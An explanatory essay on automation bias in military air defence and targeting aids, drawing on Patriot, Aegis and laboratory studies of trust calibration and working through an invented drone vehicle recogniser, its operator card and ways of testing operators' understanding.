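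Telling the crew that fired on the Tornado that the system sometimes confused aircraft with missiles might not have been enough. They also needed a check they could complete in ten seconds, and practice in doing it. Army investigators criticised the training for its "rote drills". Crews have since practised on incidents like those of 2003 and learned how to question the system's classifications.

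Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for over 35 years, considers these changes incomplete. Training has not become much longer, and operators change jobs before they become proficient. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he has a reason to see the shootdowns as predictable. But the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, independently reached a similar conclusion, reporting after a test it assessed in 2013 that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements.

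### How the Navy used Aegis

The Navy's Aegis air-defence system can also engage targets automatically, but crews have more say in when it does. Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* describes how an Aegis captain approves "doctrine statements", written rules that set which kinds of track the system may engage and with how much human involvement. No weapon can fire while a hardware switch is off, as it normally is. Crews who help to set the system's rules before a mission are more likely to know what it will do when they throw a switch.

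*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the Army and the Navy. It concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their doctrine, training and certification can build in automation bias. After 2003 the Army tested a new Patriot command post that resembled the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, because it no longer thought two people in a van were enough.

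Training may explain only part of any difference between the Aegis and Patriot records. An Aegis ship also has a larger crew and better connections than a Patriot battery had in Iraq, where a battery could be "very much alone", as the Defense Science Board put it.

In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the system's data correctly showed the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. More scepticism about the system would not have helped, because the error came from people misreading its data under stress.

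### What happens when people learn about errors

Experiments have tested what kinds of information improve an operator's reliance on an aid. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied a simulated device that queries a target's transponder and reports "unknown" if it receives no friendly reply. An "unknown" target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder.

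How a soldier should respond to "unknown" depends on *p*, the share of unknown targets that are hostile. The soldier should shoot only if what they see is at least β times as likely for a hostile target as for any other:

β = *C* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

Here *C* is how many times worse it is to shoot a friend or civilian than to spare an enemy. Suppose *C* is 10. If *p*, the share of unknown targets that are hostile, is 80%, β is 2.5. If *p* is only 60%, β is about 6.7, so the soldier needs evidence almost three times as strong before shooting. A soldier who does not know *p* can't make this adjustment.

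The device's reliability varied during the experiment, and half of the 24 participants were told how reliable it was. They adjusted their readiness to shoot to these changes more appropriately than the others did. However, participants' beliefs about the device's reliability did not correlate with how much they relied on it, so people who know a reliability figure may not act on it. The groups were small, and the invented operator faces a harder problem because the recogniser's reliability depends on the road and the light.

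Explaining why a system might err can also make people trust it too much. *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students used an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable versions, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation raised trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted.

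Operators may treat a mistake as an isolated exception once it has been explained to them. If an instructor says that glare on wet asphalt causes the recogniser to make errors, the operator may infer that it works well in all other conditions. The instructor should therefore give the failure rate along with the explanation.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports similar trouble among 457 clinicians, who diagnosed 73% of cases correctly without AI. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also displayed the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it, which could have exposed the bias, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the level without AI.

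In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias in a security setting by having about 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most.

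This suggests that a short introductory course could leave operators overconfident. But the experiment didn't test the effect of a course, because it compared people who already differed in their knowledge and trained no one. Professional experience doesn't reliably protect people from overrelying on automation either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research in which inexperienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's recommendations, and another study in which experienced pilots more often missed problems that their automation had not flagged.

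### From the laboratory to combat

Participants in such experiments see many targets in a short time and lose nothing if they are wrong. A Patriot crew may wait days for a target. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's inquiry, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A crew that sees an aid fail once in a year can't learn its weaknesses the way someone who sees several failures in an hour can.

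Combat may reduce automation bias or make it worse. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose, which might lead operators to check more, but a ten-second limit would lead them to check less. An army can reasonably use the experiments to choose what to try, such as disclosing failure rates, but it shouldn't expect effects of the same size in combat.

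### Failures that do not fit a short rule

These experiments used aids whose reliability could be described in one sentence. A learned component may fail in scattered combinations of conditions, and each combination needs its own exception in the description.

Suppose that the invented recogniser fails in every combination that includes both a wet road and a low sun, and works in all the others. It then fails in 108 of the 972 combinations in the developer's table. The instruction "Do a full search over wet roads" is easy to remember, but it covers 324 combinations, so the operator loses the recogniser's help in 216 where it works. With "Do a full search over wet roads when the sun is below 40°", the operator loses far less help but has to judge both the road and the sun's height.

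The number of combinations is a poor measure of what is lost, because some are much more common than others. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 passes are over wet roads, and the sun is low on 50 of those. Suppose also that operators remember the short rule on 98% of wet-road passes and apply the longer one correctly on 90%.

| Rule | Passes with a quick scan where the recogniser fails | Unnecessary full searches |
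|---|---|---|
| Full search over wet roads | 1 | 147 |
| Full search over wet roads when the sun is low | 5 | 15 |

The longer rule saves 132 searches but results in four more dangerous passes. An army with plenty of operators would probably choose the short rule. If roads are wet only from morning dew, the short rule adds almost no searches, because the sun is low on nearly every wet-road pass.

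The drone can also check part of the longer rule by calculating the sun's height. If the screen displays "sun low", the operator only has to judge whether the road is wet.

These ways of telling operators about failures don't work well if testers find a dozen, each with two or three conditions. A planning program could then take the route, the hour and the weather forecast and list only the failures the patrol might meet. If the forecast is right, the operator would have one or two to remember, and perhaps none for a midday patrol over dry roads.

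A list of known failures can't include the ones nobody has found. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, a report on a United Nations study, makes this point about targeting cameras. Soldiers can look out for an error that testing revealed, but they may have no reason to suspect one that testing missed until after the shooting.

A rule that applies in all conditions gives some protection against these failures. The invented army could forbid operators to report a road clear based on the boxes alone. Suppose the recogniser misses 4% of vehicles and an operator's quick scan misses 20%. If their misses were independent, together they would miss only 0.8%. The real figure would be higher, because glare and shadow make vehicles harder for both to detect.

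### Confidence on the screen

Unlike a printed rule, a display can adapt to the situation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested such a display with 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator. A neural network advised them on handling ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only its overall reliability, and the other half also saw its current confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to reverse a response that was not working.

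This is encouraging because the participants were professionals doing a realistic task, but the benefit depends on the confidence scores being informative. The Air Force's experimental recogniser gave high scores to answers that were mostly wrong, so its operators would have been better off without the scores. Armies should check confidence scores against actual results in each important condition before displaying them.

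Even accurate confidence scores may not improve decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust, but this alone did not make their final decisions more accurate. People also need to know something that the model does not. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had such knowledge in 1983, when a warning system reported five American missiles. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five, and reported a malfunction.

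For vehicles the invented drone misses, a message about conditions, such as "Above 290 m: full search", is more useful than a score beside each box, which would not help because a missed vehicle has no box. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) also suggests notifying operators at the edge of the design domain, but acknowledges that the edge may be hard to detect.

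They also warn about outputs that flip back and forth near a threshold. If the drone moves between 288 and 292 metres, a message with a single limit at 290 will flicker, and the operator will learn to ignore it. To prevent this, the developer can make the message appear at 290 metres and disappear only below 280.

### Practice with failures

Operators can also learn a system's limits by seeing it fail. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those whose training had included rare failures of the aid checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards. Hawley likewise recommends "tough cases" that force Patriot trainees to think instead of repeating a drill.

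The invented army can train operators with the video from its test flights. Trainees could watch 60 passes, including some of the wet-road passes on which the recogniser drew no box, and mark the vehicles they see before being shown the answers. This teaches them what a failure looks like, which a written rule can't do.

Practice can also mislead operators into thinking that the recogniser is useless if half of the training passes contain a failure, much as Dzindolet's students came to distrust a reliable aid. The instructor should finish by giving the real miss rates, which are about 60 in 100 vehicles over wet roads at around 220 metres with a low sun, and about four in 100 elsewhere below 300 metres.

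Each method covers a weakness of the others. Rules still work when the display fails, the display can react to a change that planners did not foresee, and practice helps operators recognise trouble without either. Practice takes the most time and its effects fade, so the army should save it for failures that are both likely and dangerous.

### The operator's card

The card for version 1.0 of the invented recogniser follows the army's certificate, which excludes all wet roads. The operator therefore doesn't need to know about the height of the sun.

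| Vehicle recogniser, version 1.0 | Expires 30 September |
|---|---|
| A box means | Look here. The vehicle may be civilian |
| No box means | A vehicle may still be there. Even in good conditions, about 1 military vehicle in 25 gets no box |
| Quick scan is enough | By day, over a dry road, for vehicles in the open, from 150 to 290 metres, with one drone per operator |
| Do a full search | Wet road, nets, trees, any other height, or any warning on the screen |
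| Before you designate | Check the magnified image. This takes about eight seconds. If you run out of time, do not designate |
| If the link drops | The drone circles while its battery allows, then flies home |
| Tell the test team | The time and place of any vehicle that got no box |

All the exceptions call for the same action, so an operator who forgets which exception applies can still respond correctly. The card gives the miss rate as "1 in 25" because many people reason better with counts than with percentages, as Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995). The card omits the reasons for the limits because those belong in training, where an instructor can answer questions.

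An enemy who captured a card listing the system's limits would learn to move on wet roads. The army could keep the list on a tablet that operators can erase, but then they couldn't read it when the battery is flat. Printing only the approved conditions would reveal less, though an enemy could still work out much of what was left out.

### After an update

An update that makes a recogniser more accurate can still make its operators less effective. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed experimentally that a more accurate model can reduce the combined performance of person and machine if it makes mistakes where the old one was reliable, because people continue to trust it there.

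Testers at DOT&E found that PDB-7, a version of Patriot's software, did better than its predecessor against some threats and worse against others. The details are classified.

Version 1.1 of the invented recogniser is better over wet roads, but elsewhere it missed 20 vehicles that version 1.0 had found. The notice to operators should begin with what got worse and state that the restriction on wet roads still applies. Announcing only the improvement would be dangerous. If the testers know what the 20 new misses have in common, operators should see some of them on video before they fly. Otherwise, operators should do full searches until the testers find out. The screen should also show the version number, because a unit may have some drones on each version but the card for only one.

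### Checking that operators understood

A signature proves only that an operator received the card, and attending a course is not much better evidence that the operator understands it. In 2005 and 2006, Hawley's team watched soldiers prepare for a test of new Patriot software. The soldiers completed the training events without reaching the required performance. Hawley also cautions against relying on questionnaires, because operators who are new to a system "don't know what they don't know".

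The army should therefore test what operators do. Suppose that 60 operators in three groups watch recorded passes, half of them made within the approved conditions and half outside them. The first group has no card, the second has the card above, and the third has a card that lists only dangers. The testers record how often each operator settles for a quick scan. The results are invented.

| Group | Quick scan within the limits | Quick scan outside the limits | Difference |
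|---|---|---|---|
| No card | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| The card above | 85% | 20% | 65 points |
| Dangers only | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

The third group does the fewest dangerous quick scans, but its operators also distrust the recogniser where it works, so the army would gain little from having bought it. A test for overtrust alone would miss this and rank the third group's card first. The difference between the two columns is a better measure of calibration. The second group still does only a quick scan on one in five passes outside the limits, so its card needs more work or its operators need more practice with it.

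The testers should repeat the exercise with a ten-second limit and several video feeds, and again a month later. They should include a few failures that aren't on any card, to see whether operators notice them.

To qualify an individual operator, the army could show them ten passes outside the limits and require them to choose a full search on at least nine. Someone who guesses has about a 1% chance of passing, and someone who follows the card 95% of the time has about a 91% chance. Planners and commanders should take a version of the test too, since they choose the hour of the patrol and the number of drones per operator.

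Operators' habits may change after they qualify, so Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring them for unusual patterns of acceptance. Suppose one box in 20 is wrong and an operator accepts 100 in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 were right is about 0.6%, so the operator has almost certainly accepted at least one wrong box. A supervisor should look at the video before blaming anyone, because the operator may have been watching four drones at once.
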